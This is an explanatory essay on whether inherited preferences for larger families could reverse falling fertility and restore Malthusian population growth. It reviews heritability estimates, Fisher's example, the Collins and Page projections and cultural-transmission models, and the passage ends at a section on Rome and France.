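# Will fertility selection end the demographic transition and restore Malthusian growth?

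## The argument and its premises

Fertility selection is the spread through a population of inherited traits, genetic or cultural, that lead people to have more children. Birth rates have fallen in almost every country over the past two centuries, and many demographers expect them to stay low, but some economists and biologists disagree. They argue that people inclined towards large families leave more descendants than others, and if enough of those descendants share the inclination, average family size should eventually rise again. In the boldest version of this argument, population then keeps growing until the gains in living standards since the Industrial Revolution are gone.

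### Births, deaths and incomes

The fall in births is half of the demographic transition, the shift from high death and birth rates to low ones as a society grows richer. Death rates usually fall first. Until birth rates follow, the population grows fast because parents have as many children as before and far more of those children survive. Later transitions have been much faster than early ones. In *Demographic Transitions*, Fernández-Villaverde and Guner (2026) found that completed declines in birth rates took more than 150 years on average if they began before 1870, but about 35 years if they began between 1960 and 1990.

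Demographers usually measure births by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at a given year's birth rates. Our World in Data's *Fertility rate* (2026) sets out the calculation: add up the yearly births per woman in each of the seven five-year age groups from 15–19 to 45–49, then multiply by five, since a woman spends five years in each group. Because the rate is based on a single year's births rather than women's completed lives, it dips temporarily when women put off having children from their twenties to their thirties, even if each of them ends up with as many children as her mother had.

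Replacement fertility is the number of children per woman at which each generation is as large as the last, about 2.1 where child mortality is low. It is above 2 because slightly more boys than girls are born and some girls die before they can have children. More girls die young in poor countries, so Fernández-Villaverde and Guner put replacement fertility for the whole world closer to 2.2.

World fertility is now very near replacement. Geruso and Spears (2026) report in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that it was about 5 births per woman in 1950 and that two-thirds of people now live in countries below replacement. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), still the newest edition of the UN projections, puts world fertility at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick write in an abstract that appears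 in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) that "humanity is likely below replacement fertility" as of 2026.

Population keeps rising for decades after fertility falls below the replacement rate, because the large cohorts born earlier are still having children. Projections differ on when it will peak and at what size. The United Nations (2024) expects growth from 8.2 billion people in 2024 to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the peak at 10.6 billion in 2092. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) reports that Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect a peak of only about 9 billion, around 2056.

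Before the demographic transition, most societies lived in something close to a Malthusian regime, in which population grows whenever income exceeds subsistence, and this growth brings income back down to subsistence. Subsistence here means the income at which a population can just replace itself. The English economist Thomas Robert Malthus described the mechanism in 1798. When a better plough makes people richer, they marry earlier and fewer of their children die. The larger population has to live off the same land, where each additional worker adds less food than the one before, so income per head falls until the land supports more people at the old standard of living. Subsistence in this sense need not mean hunger, because where people marry late, births match deaths at a higher income than where they marry young.

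The Malthusian mechanism depends on richer people raising more children. The demographic transition broke that link, which is partly why modern incomes could rise and stay high.

### Why low fertility puzzles a biologist

Animals generally reproduce more when they have more to eat, but over the past 150 years humans have had fewer children as food became more plentiful. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions*, a study of Finnish mothers, calls the decline puzzling at first glance for this reason. Natural selection spreads the inherited traits that leave the most descendants. In a rich country nearly every child reaches adulthood, so a couple who could raise four children but stop at one leave a quarter of the descendants they could have. *Is there still evolution in the human population?* concludes that once almost all children survive, even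 small differences in family size can strongly affect selection.

A common explanation for low fertility is that human desires evolved under conditions that no longer exist. For most of history, people did not need a strong wish for a fourth child to have one, because a desire for sex and some tenderness towards babies were enough. Contraception separated sex from childbearing, and the Institute for Family Studies' *Will Evolution Undo the Demographic Transition?* argues that a high sex drive is no longer enough by itself. Present conditions presumably favour people who consciously want children and do not stop after one or two.

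If that is right, the fall in fertility itself starts selection. Collins and Richards (2012) explain in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* that selection uses up the variation it works on when the environment is stable. Any inherited trait that strongly raised the number of surviving children would have spread to nearly everyone long ago, and the remaining differences in family size would come mostly from luck and circumstance. A sudden change in conditions can make previously irrelevant traits decisive. Collins and Richards compare this to a gene variant affecting salt retention, which was neutral in Africa but spread quickly once people moved to cooler latitudes, where retaining salt was harmful.

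The contraceptive pill shows how many such traits there might be. Collins (2013), in *Fertility is going to go up*, lists several ways women with the same access to the pill could differ: how much they want a child, whether they are willing to take the pill, whether they take it as instructed, how well it works in their bodies, and whether side effects make them stop. Inherited differences in any of these began to affect family size only when the pill arrived.

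### Fisher's two types

The British statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher gave the classic illustration of how fast fertility selection could work in *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930). Fisher was a eugenicist whose interest in the subject came from the higher birth rates of the poorer classes, but the arithmetic does not depend on his politics. As Collins and Richards retell the example, 97% of a population belong to a less fertile type and 3% to a type with twice as many children. The ratio of the more fertile type to the less fertile type doubles every generation, so after five generations it has risen from 3:97 to 96:97, and the two types are practically equal in number.

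Fisher's example concerns only shares. To see what happens to population size, suppose the less fertile type has 1.5 children per woman, the more fertile type has 3, and the replacement rate is 2.1.

| Generation | Fertile type's share | Average children per woman | Population (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 1.55 | 100 |
| 2 | 11% | 1.67 | 56 |
| 4 | 33% | 2.00 | 38 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.25 | 36 |
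| 6 | 66% | 2.50 | 38 |
| 8 | 89% | 2.83 | 59 |
| 10 | 97% | 2.95 | 110 |

Average fertility seems hardly to change for the first two generations, and it doesn't rise above replacement until the fifth. By then the population has shrunk to just over a third of its starting size, which it regains in the tenth generation, nearly 300 years after the start. Fertility selection is therefore compatible with a long and deep population decline.

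The example assumes that every child takes after its parents completely, that the types never mix, and that the twofold gap lasts forever. Gaps of that size have certainly existed. Collins (2011), in *Variation in reproductive success*, quotes Fisher as reporting that, among people who died in Australia in 1912, one-seventh of the women had borne half of all the children, in families of eight or more. But Fisher warned against treating all of that difference as selective. Some couples have eight children because they married early or by chance, and their children inherit no tendency to do the same.

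### The steps of the argument

With these assumptions in the open, the full argument runs as follows.

1. Inclinations to have children differ from person to person, and they pass to offspring.
2. High-fertility types leave more than enough children who stay high-fertility to replace themselves.
3. New downward pressures on fertility do not keep cancelling the gain.

So fertility returns above replacement.

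4. Population growth then outlasts growth in output.
5. Nobody coordinates to limit births.

So incomes fall to subsistence.

The premise about inheritance is the easiest to grant. Inheritance can be cultural as well as genetic, so the premise doesn't require a gene for large families. A religious community that brings up its children to marry young would satisfy it. The premise also doesn't depend on why fertility fell. Collins often heard the objection that birth rates respond to policy, incentives and women's opportunities. He answered that people also differ in how they respond, and that if some of that difference is inherited, selection can act on it. Twin and family studies can estimate how much is inherited.

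The argument requires more than resemblance between parents and children, and premise 2 specifies how much more. Let *n* be the number of children per woman in the fertile type and *r* its retention, the share of children born into a high-fertility group who keep its high fertility as adults. Without converts, the type grows only if *n* × *r* is greater than about 2.1. At six children per woman, a retention of 35% is just about enough, while at three it has to be 70%. The table assumes 100%. If retention were 60% at three children per woman, and those who left had 1.5 children like everyone else, the fertile type's share would rise for a time, then level off at a fifth of the population. Average fertility would level off at 1.8, so the population would keep shrinking.

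Fertility trends since Collins and Richards wrote count against premise 3. Fertility in developed countries had risen from 1.56 in the late 1990s to 1.66 in 2005–10, and they proposed that this was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. Collins admitted that further shocks might come, but he suspected that most had already played out in the developed world. Fertility then fell again. Fernández-Villaverde and Guner report that between 2010 and 2023 it dropped from 1.86 to 1.28 in Finland, from 2.02 to 1.64 in France and from 1.23 to 0.72 in South Korea. *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States* (Chamie 2026) reports that the US rate has reached a record low of 1.6. Selection may have been operating throughout, outweighed by a stronger push in the other direction, but the prediction about timing was wrong, and it is unclear how many more such pushes there could be.

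A return to above-replacement fertility would not by itself make people poorer. World population growth peaked at over 2% a year in the early 1960s, and average incomes rose because output grew faster. Premise 4 is that output cannot outgrow population forever, while a population under selection for fertility can keep growing as long as it has enough to live on. Premise 5 rules out one way to avoid this outcome. A society that foresaw the problem could cap family size, but the cap would have to bind everyone. If it exempted even a small group, that group's share of the population would grow, as the fertile type's does in Fisher's example.

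### Three conclusions

People who discuss this argument often conflate three conclusions: that fertility stops falling, that population grows again, and that incomes return to subsistence. Each requires more assumptions than the one before, and writers who have taken up Fisher's idea since 1930 have defended different ones.

Fertility will stop falling if parents partly pass on their inclinations about having children and new pressures to have fewer weaken until selection can offset them. It could then settle at 1.5 or 1.8 children per woman, with each generation smaller than the last. Caroline Foster took roughly this view in 2000. According to Collins and Richards, she argued that an inherited "need to nurture" would lead most women to want at least one child, and that fertility had probably fallen almost as far as it would. Fertility in most rich countries has dropped considerably since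 then, so the limit, if there is one, is lower than she thought.

Renewed population growth requires premise 2 to hold at full strength and selection to keep outweighing the pressures that lower fertility. In 2002, Murphy and Wang simulated the population of England and Wales from 1850 to 2050. Even weak inheritance of family size made the 2050 population two and a half times as large as it was with no inheritance. Robert Rowthorn showed in 2011 that if religiosity is heritable, religious people's larger families will spread it and raise fertility. Collins and Richards went furthest, with genetic models in which fertility usually rises back above replacement within a few generations. They were interested in pensions and the care of the old, which would be easier to pay for if there were more young people than governments expected.

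The prediction of a return to subsistence also depends on the premises about output and coordination, and far fewer people have defended it. Its best-known advocate is the economist Robin Hanson. Collins also names Hanson among the bloggers who raised the selection idea before he did.

Many demographers accept none of the three. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* gives their main reason, that recent short baby booms did not reverse the long-term trend, but adds that it may be dubious to treat low fertility as a permanent equilibrium without a strong theory of why it should be one. Geruso and Spears make a better case from history. They count the children that women born in a given year had over their whole lives, which removes the distortion from postponed births, and find that where this number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. This is strong evidence about the next few decades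 but weaker evidence against selection, since in Fisher's example, too, the first two generations would show very little. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect at most a small rebound, and guess that only very religious societies will sustain even 1.8 children per woman. Yet in their closing remarks, which Sawyer (2026) reposted in *New Paper*, they allow that AI or "shifts in population composition" could change all of this, and fertility selection would produce such a shift.

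## How heritable family size is, and what the Collins models predict

How fast fertility selection can work depends on how strongly children take after their parents in family size. For people who had their children in recent decades, estimates of the genetic share of differences in family size range from about 3% to about 35%. The range is wide partly because researchers have used similar names for different quantities.

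### What heritability measures

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait, within one population at one time, that is due to genetic differences. If family size has a heritability of 0.3, genetic differences account for 30% of the variance in how many children people have. This does not mean that genes determine 30% of any one person's family size, nor does it explain why Koreans have fewer children than Kenyans. Because heritability is a share, it can change while people's genes stay the same. A plague that killed mothers at random, for example, would lower heritability by adding non-genetic differences in family size.

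Children can also resemble their parents because of how they grew up. The correlation between parents' and children's family sizes, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match perfectly, reflects both genes and upbringing. If only genes mattered, their effects added up, and couples paired off at random, the correlation between one parent and a child would be half the heritability, since a child gets half its genes from each parent. A correlation of 0.2 would then imply a heritability of 0.4, whereas heritability would be zero if the same correlation came only from upbringing.

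Heritability is easy to confuse with the relationship between parents' and children's fertility. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2019) cites a 1999 review by the demographer Michael Murphy as finding a heritability of about 0.2 in societies that had been through the demographic transition. Collins and Richards correctly describe the same figure as the relationship between parents' and children's fertility.

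Fisher tried to separate genes from upbringing by comparing women with their grandmothers as well as their mothers. He found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each additional child her mother had had, and 0.11 more for each additional child her grandmother had had. If daughters had simply copied their mothers, the grandmother's effect should have been about 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.04. Genetic resemblance halves with each generation, so genetic inheritance predicts about half of 0.21, close to the 0.11 he found. Fisher concluded that heritability was about 0.4. But a religion or social class can also last for generations in a family, and that would keep the grandmother's effect high even without genetic inheritance.

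### Why heritability rose when births fell

In most populations that did not limit births, parents and children barely resembled each other in family size. *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries* (Murphy 2013) cites a correlation of 0.02 among 10,931 pairs of English mothers and daughters from the mid-sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* gives a correlation of −0.006 across 43,081 pairs between 1700 and 1920, which is indistinguishable from zero.

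Icelandic brothers and sisters did have similar numbers of children, with a correlation of 0.19. Siblings share about half their genes, as a parent and child do, so inherited tendencies should have produced a similar correlation between parents and children. More likely, siblings had similar numbers of children because they lived through the same harvests and epidemics.

One reason parents' and children's family sizes were not linked is that selection had already removed most of the relevant genetic variation. Another is that people had little choice. Where a woman's age at marriage depended on custom and property, and she then had children until menopause or death, how much she liked babies made little difference to how many she had. Once couples could decide for themselves, differences in what they wanted began to affect the size of their families.

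Data on Danish twins fit this second explanation well. *Is Fertility Behavior in Our Genes?* (Kohler, Rodgers and Christensen 1999) compared twins born in 1870–1910 with twins born in 1953–64 and found that the influence of genes depended on sex and social conditions. Among women in the earlier group, heritability was close to zero before the transition and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during it. *Education, Fertility, and Heritability* (Kohler and Rodgers 2003) describes the movement as "from essentially 0 to .40 and back again" and adds that nearly the same pattern recurred when births fell again from the late 1960s. A population's genes don't change that quickly, so these shifts reflect changes in how much existing genetic differences affected fertility.

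The Hutterites, a religious community in North America that used no birth control, are an exception to the near-zero correlations. Murphy cites correlations in family size of 0.31 between couples and their sons and 0.23 between couples and their daughters. The sample is small, at 161 genealogies, but Hutterites live very similar lives, and when circumstances vary little, inherited differences account for more of the remaining variation.

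### Twins and parents

Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, but both kinds usually grow up in the same home. If identical twins are more alike in family size, genes are the natural explanation. Kohler and Rodgers applied this reasoning to 2,729 pairs of Danish twins born between 1953 and 1962. Among women, the correlation in number of children was 0.38 for identical twins and 0.16 for fraternal twins; among men, it was 0.30 and 0.17. They estimated a heritability of 0.35 for women and 0.25 for men. The twins' shared home explained only 2% of the variation among women and 5% among men.

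The genes involved probably affect behaviour more than the ability to conceive. In *Behavior genetic modeling of human fertility*, Rodgers, Kohler and colleagues (2001) found that genes influenced the age at which Danish twins first tried for a baby more than how many children they had.

There are two reasons to treat 0.35 as a high estimate. First, identical twins may influence each other more than fraternal twins do. Kohler and Rodgers reply that twins whose families were wrong about whether they were identical still tend to be as alike as their actual genes would predict, and that studies of cousins and half-siblings support the same conclusion for fertility. That is only a partial answer, because Murphy notes that in Danish and Norwegian registers siblings affect each other's childbearing beyond what they get from their parents, and identical twins are often unusually close. Second, the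 correlation for identical twin women, 0.38, is more than twice the 0.16 for fraternal twin women. Kohler and Rodgers take this as a hint that some of the genetic effect depends on particular combinations of variants. Parents pass on variants one at a time, which breaks up these combinations, so selection can act on them only weakly.

Studies of parents and children cover many more countries. Murphy gathered surveys of 46 populations in 28 countries and found a median correlation of 0.14 between parents' and children's family sizes. Even if all of this correlation were genetic, heritability would be 0.28. Each additional sibling was associated with about 4% more children, or about 3% more after he allowed for education and, in some surveys, churchgoing. The correlations were highest in eastern and southern Europe and lowest in North America. They had stopped rising, but he saw no sign of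 a decline.

The link has weakened in France. Beaujouan and Solaz (2019), in *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, used a large survey attached to the 2011 census and found that the correlation between women's family size and their parents' fell from 0.19 for women born in 1942–46 to 0.15 for those born in 1962–66. After adjusting for both generations' occupation and birthplace, and for the women's own education, they found the link half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for those born in the 1920s. The two-child family had spread among people from every kind of home, and growing up in a large family now mainly raised the chance of having a third child. Beaujouan and Solaz had expected genetic influence to strengthen the link over time and upbringing to weaken it, so the decline suggests that much of the earlier resemblance came from upbringing.

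Selection would not favour large families if people from them had many children but few grandchildren. Collins and Page report that a 2014 Swedish study by Zietsch and colleagues found that the genetic influences on numbers of children and of grandchildren were identical. In *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022) looked for a trade-off between numbers of children and grandchildren in data on 409,629 British people and found none. People whose parents had more children than others in the parents' generation tended to have slightly more themselves, with a correlation of 0.1.

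### The much lower estimates from DNA

Researchers can also estimate heritability without twins. They measure how similar unrelated people are at hundreds of thousands of common DNA variants and check whether genetically similar pairs also have more similar numbers of children. Collins and Page cite a 2015 study of this kind by Tropf and colleagues as further evidence that genes affect family size.

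Newer and larger datasets suggest that common genetic variants explain very little of the variation in family size. For a study of breast cancer, Young, Erten and colleagues (2026) estimated its heritability at 2.2%, using results for 785,604 people (*No genome-wide correlations and little shared genetic architecture between reproductive life-history traits*). They also used family data, where differences in background can't be mistaken for genetic effects because chance decides which of a parent's two copies of a gene a child receives. That gave 2.7%, with a standard error of 0.8. Since this is no lower than the first estimate, the small genetic signal is probably real. In a single Dutch sample of 4,602 women they got 12.8%, but the standard error of 9.8 is too large to rule out either a heritability near zero or the twin estimates.

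Part of the gap between 3% and 35% arises because the lower estimate covers only common genetic variants. Rare variants could account for more of it. Some variants could also raise family size in one country but not in another, and their effects would then largely cancel out in a dataset that pools many countries. In either case, the Collins models could still be roughly right about a single country. But if the twin studies overstate heritability, or pick up combinations of variants that parents cannot pass on intact, the models use too high a figure. The evidence does not yet show which explanation matters most.

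### One shock and two gene variants

Collins and Richards begin with a population in which every woman has 3.6 children on average, close to the baby-boom peak in Australia and the United States. Then a shock, which could be the pill or better jobs for women, cuts the average to 1.8. A gene comes in a high-fertility and a low-fertility variant, and every person carries two copies. Women of the high-fertility type still have 3.6 children after the shock. Collins and Richards set the low-fertility type's number so that the population average is 1.8.

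Recovery then depends on how common the high-fertility type is at the start. If it makes up 1% of the population and one copy of the variant is enough to produce it, fertility passes replacement within seven generations, or about 200 years, but takes more than 20 generations to return to 3.6. If two copies are needed, passing replacement takes 19 generations, because most copies are in women who carry only one, which has no effect on their fertility. If the high-fertility type starts at 40%, fertility is above replacement in the next generation.

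The fast recovery depends on an implausible split in family size. For 40% of women to have 3.6 children while the average is 1.8, the other 60% must average only 0.6. No rich country in 2013 was divided like that. If the high-fertility type starts at 1% instead, the low-fertility type has a far more plausible 1.78 children, but recovery is slow. It is slower than in Fisher's two-type example because a man's variants don't affect his partner's family size. Selection therefore works only through mothers, and a rare variant's share grows by about half in each generation instead of doubling.

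### The breeder's equation

In that model, a daughter's genetic variants fully determine her fertility. Collins and Richards relax this assumption in another model by using the breeder's equation, in which a trait's mean changes each generation by its heritability times the selection differential. The selection differential is the trait's mean among parents, weighted by their number of children, minus its mean in the whole population.

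Suppose half of all women have one child and half have three. The mean is 2, but three out of every four children grow up in a family of three, so the average child comes from a family of 2.5. The difference between the two, 0.5, is the selection differential. With a heritability of 0.2, mean family size in the next generation would be 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 higher. The selection differential for family size always equals the variance divided by the mean, so selection is faster where family size varies more.

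Collins and Richards assume that family sizes vary up to a maximum of ten children, about the number Hutterite women had. In their model, the selection differential is 1 minus a tenth of mean family size. At a mean of 1.8 children, the differential is 0.82, so with a heritability of 0.2, fertility rises by 0.16 to 1.96 in the next generation. It reaches 2.12, just above replacement, in the generation after that, and would be about 3.3 after ten generations. The increase per generation shrinks very gradually as the mean approaches ten.

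### Replacing the UN's long-run average

Collins and Page put the breeder's equation into the United Nations' forecasting model. In that model, once a country has completed its fertility decline, its fertility drifts back towards a long-run average, with random ups and downs in each five-year period. They replaced this drift with selection and kept the rest of the model. They set heritability at 0.3, the middle of the 0.2 to 0.4 range they found in the literature, and treated a generation as six five-year periods.

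Adding heritability raises projected world fertility in 2095–2100 from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman. That is still below the 2.52 of 2010–15, because African fertility keeps declining in both versions. World population reaches 12.4 billion in 2100 instead of 11.3 billion, and the chance that it stops growing this century is under 5%, compared with 30% in earlier UN-based work. Europe ends the century with about 800 million people, compared with 660 million in the UN model. The extra births do little for public finances by then, since Europe has about one person of working age for each child or pensioner in both versions, down from 1.6 at the time of the forecast.

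The predicted rise in fertility follows from two assumptions and can be calculated without running the model. Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern that results when births occur independently and at random across families. The selection differential is the variance in family size divided by the mean, and in a Poisson distribution the two are equal, so the differential is one child whatever the level of fertility. Multiplying it by the assumed heritability of 0.3 gives a rise of 0.3 children per 30-year generation, or 0.05 in each five-year period. The model therefore predicts the same gain for a country with 1.2 children per woman as for one with 2.5, and the rise never slows.

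Collins and Page's projection for Europe, 2.46 children per woman at the end of the century, fits this. The 17 five-year steps from 2010–15 to 2095–2100 add 0.85 children, so fertility must have started at about 1.61, close to Europe's actual fertility in the early 2010s. Their projection of 2.67 for North America implies a start of 1.82, which is also about right.

Family sizes vary less than a Poisson distribution would predict, because so many people have exactly two children. Kohler and Rodgers's means and standard deviations for Danish twins imply selection differentials of about 0.6 to 0.8 for women born between 1955 and 1962. The choice of heritability matters even more. The table applies the same calculation to Europe with a selection differential of 0.65 and three measures of inheritance. The middle measure comes from Murphy's figure of 4% more children per sibling, or about 0.08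 children for someone who would otherwise have two. Doubling this to count both parents gives 0.16.

| Basis for the inheritance figure | Inheritance | Selection differential | Rise per generation | Europe in 2095–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collins and Page's assumptions | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 2.46 |
| Same heritability, Danish spread of family sizes | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 2.16 |
| Murphy's sibling effect, genes and upbringing together | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 1.90 |
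| Young and colleagues' family-based DNA estimate | 0.027 | 0.65 | 0.02 | 1.66 |

Selection raises fertility in every row of the table, but lifts it above replacement by 2100 only if heritability is near the twin estimates. The DNA figure is best treated as a minimum. Murphy's estimate is probably the best guide to what selection can do over a generation or two, because it directly measures how much people from larger families differ from others, whatever the cause. With Murphy's estimate, European fertility would be rising by about 0.02 every five years, far too little to notice among ordinary fluctuations.

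### What Collins and Page take for granted

Collins and Page acknowledge that their most important assumption is that nothing new will push fertility down. They mention that robots, new reproductive medicine or virtual reality good enough to replace human company could do so. They argue that a new shock would have to be of a different kind, because people in rich countries already have almost complete control over births, and the families now growing as a share of the population have kept their fertility up despite that control. Fertility in most rich countries has fallen since. According to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025), the age at first birth also rose markedly across Europe and the United States in the late twentieth century, even though selection strongly favoured women who had children early.

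Their forecast also holds heritability at 0.3 until 2100, although they note that it changed within a few decades in Denmark. A fall in heritability could slow the rise, and if the variants that selection had favoured stopped affecting family size, the gains already made would disappear too.

Collins and Page cite a 2016 study by Tropf and colleagues of 31,396 people in six countries, which suggests that different genetic variants affect family size in different places. Selection can also favour opposite traits in different circumstances. Collins and Page note that wealthier people had more children before the demographic transition, whereas wealthier women, at least, now have fewer. In Britain, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui found that variants associated with more education and higher earnings went with smaller families overall, but the pattern reversed among people who had become parents late.

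## Whether selection is stronger than cultural pressure towards small families

The Collins models show how fast selection could raise fertility if nothing new pushed it down. Since 2013, other pressures have lowered fertility in most rich countries by more than selection would have raised it over the same years in those models.

### The recovery that stopped

A change in the timing of births explains the rise in rich-country fertility after the late 1990s better than a change in family size does. The total fertility rate recovers when women stop postponing births, even if nobody has a larger family. Collins and Richards had some reason to think the rise would last, since it also appeared in Japan and among native-born women elsewhere, and so did not depend on immigration. But Geruso and Spears, quoted in *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), count 24 countries where some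 generation of women averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. No later generation in any of those countries has averaged 2.1.

The annual rates have since fallen too. The European Union's rate was 1.34 in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001 and down from a 20-year high of 1.57, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fertility falls to historic low, exposing decades-long population challenge* (2026). Aris reports that Singapore's rate fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.87 in 2025.

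The European fall of 0.23 children allows a rough comparison of the two forces. If selection raised fertility by 0.3 children per generation, as Collins and Page assumed, it would take 23 years to make up the loss. At 0.1 per generation, the rate Murphy's surveys imply, it would take about 70 years.

The downward pressure on fertility shows little sign of easing. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick split each country's fertility since 1950 into a part shared by the whole world and a trend specific to that country. Of the 236 country trends, 219 point downwards and none is levelling off. Their tentative explanation is that modern society, built around large organisations and formal credentials, makes it harder to raise a third child and easier to have none.

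If low fertility has one lasting cause, such as the expense of raising children, people who have three children anyway should slowly become more common. But if its causes keep changing, each new one could reverse the rise in fertility that selection produced under the previous one.

### Inherited preferences and copied lifestyles

Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled both possibilities in 2014, and the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* (2014) describes their models. In the first, children inherit a preference for a large or a small family from their parents. They can act on it only if at least one of several randomly chosen role models already acts on the same preference. At the start, families are large, but a new preference for small ones is already widespread.

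Few people can act on this preference at first, because there are hardly any small families to copy. Suppose 5% of people have small families and everyone has ten role models. The chance that at least one of the ten has a small family is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Once 20% of people have small families, the chance rises to 89%. The small-family lifestyle therefore spreads quickly, and fertility drops.

After that, Fisher's arithmetic applies, because people who prefer small families pass the preference on to fewer children. The preference becomes rarer, and fertility rises again within the 25 generations of the simulation. Role models cannot prevent this, because people get their preference from their parents and role models affect only whether they act on it.

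In the second model, new lifestyles keep appearing, people can adopt one that nobody around them has, and some children's preferences differ from their parents'. Fertility again falls and then rises, but not to its original level. Kolk and his coauthors concluded that low fertility lasts only if culture keeps producing new ways of life with few children. This is because selection can favour resistance only to lifestyles that already exist. For example, a woman whose grandmothers had large families despite the pill is no more resistant than other women to the effect of smartphones, which Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick think have sped up the recent decline in fertility.

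Small families can also win without constant novelty, if people copy the preference itself and small families attract more imitators. Wodarz, Stipp and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary dynamics of culturally transmitted, fertility-reducing traits*, assume that slow reproducers do attract more, because they put their resources into wealth and status. Let *f* and *s* be the birth rates of fast and slow reproducers when there is plenty of room, and *c* the net rate at which people switch from fast to slow. Slow reproduction takes over completely if the death rate is below

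*s* / (1 + (*f* − *s*) / *c*).

With birth rates of 5% and 4% a year and a switching rate of 1%, the threshold is a death rate of 2% a year. The model limits population size, so when fewer people die there is less room for births. Fast reproducers then gain ground more slowly, while imitation continues at the same pace. This would explain why birth rates fell after death rates did. But the model assumes that slow reproducers stay more influential indefinitely. If people's readiness to imitate others is partly inherited, selection should favour those who imitate less.

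### Why a fertile group can still shrink

Without converts, a high-fertility group shrinks if the number of daughters per woman times the share of daughters who stay in the group is less than 1 (Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues, 2022, *Intergenerational transmission is not sufficient for positive long-term population growth*).

Their worked example includes converts. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, of whom 80% remain high-fertility. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, of whom 75% remain low-fertility and 25% switch. In the long run there are about 32.5 low-fertility women for every 100 high-fertility ones, and one generation then looks like this:

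| | Women now | Daughters | Become high-fertility | Become low-fertility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-fertility type | 100 | 120 | 96 | 24 |
| Low-fertility type | 32.5 | 10.7 | 2.7 | 8 |
| Total | 132.5 | 130.7 | 98.7 | 32 |

Both types shrink by about 1.3% per generation. But if every woman has exactly the number of children typical of her type, the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes is about 0.35, more than twice the median of 0.14 that Murphy found in real populations. A correlation between parents' and children's family sizes therefore can't show that a population will grow.

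The example shows that decline is possible, but not that it is likely, since the same population would grow if retention were 82% instead of 80%. Retention may also rise over time. Some families keep more of their children in the group than others, and if the children inherit whatever causes this, such families will make up a growing share of the group.

The survey evidence is a bigger problem for premise 2 than the algebra is. Arenberg and colleagues used surveys from 48 mostly developing countries, which have nearly 45% of the world's people and 60% of its births. In 46 of them, women born in the late 1980s had fewer children by age 30 than women born in the early 1950s. The same was true in India for all 16 groups they defined by region, religion, schooling and whether women lived in a town or a village. Delayed childbearing does not explain the decline, because it also appears in their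 counts of the children women had by older ages.

Religious Americans have more children than other Americans, but completed family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and women born in the 1970s. Geruso and Spears, quoted in Jeff Kaufman's *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023), observe that high fertility used to mean six children per woman and now means 2.5. A group at 2.5 has to keep 84% of its young people to maintain its numbers.

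### How much selection has done so far

Kaufman replies that selection can occur even while averages fall. Each of these groups contains people with strong and weak desires for children, and the share with strong desires could be rising in each while other pressures lower the average. He expects this to be happening because contraception has made the desire for children itself matter to family size.

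Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used data on mothers and daughters in 40 developing countries to measure the total effect of such processes, both genetic and cultural. He compared the daughters' average fertility with what it would have been if all their mothers had had the same number of children. The difference equals the result of the breeder's equation when heritability is replaced by the observed mother–daughter resemblance. In populations with total fertility below 3, the effect raised fertility by 4% on average. For a country at 2.5, that is 0.1 children per woman, the same gain per generation as Murphy's surveys imply for Europe. So selection pushes fertility up, but world fertility has fallen by more than half since 1950, in less than three generations.

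Vogl also found that the mother–daughter link broke down when fertility began to fall. Before then, parents with more education and skills had larger families. Their daughters were better educated and were among the first to have few children, so in many countries women from large families had fewer children than other women. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in fertility has been concentrated among poorer and less educated women, and they expect richer women to end up with more children than poorer ones. If they are right, selection would favour different families than before, and some of the earlier gains would be lost.

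Kaufman says he could be wrong if, for example, biological drives mostly lead people to have a first child and have little effect on whether they have more. Geruso and Spears's data make this a serious possibility. In countries with detailed birth data, childlessness accounts for only 37% of the fall in completed fertility between women born in 1956 and women born in 1976. The rest comes from mothers having fewer children. If a country averages 1.5 children per woman and a fifth of women have none, mothers average just under 1.9. Even if every woman there became a mother, fertility would stay below replacement unless mothers also had more children.

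In a comment on Hanson's *How Long Will Population Fall?*, Lionel Page, Collins's coauthor, agreed that it is fair to question whether fertility will recover to replacement, but said that anyone who expects culture to keep it low must explain how culture can keep offsetting the accumulating effect of selection. If selection adds 0.1 children per generation, new cultural pressures must take away another 0.1 in every generation to keep fertility level, or a whole child over ten generations. The past 70 years have brought much larger pressures, but nobody knows whether new ones can continue to emerge for 300 years. Page's argument is therefore weak as a forecast for 2100 but much stronger for 2400.

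### Rome and France

Hanson doubts that selection will soon reverse the present decline in fertility, because it did not do so during the long decline of the ancient Greek and Roman empires or over the past few centuries of falling fertility.

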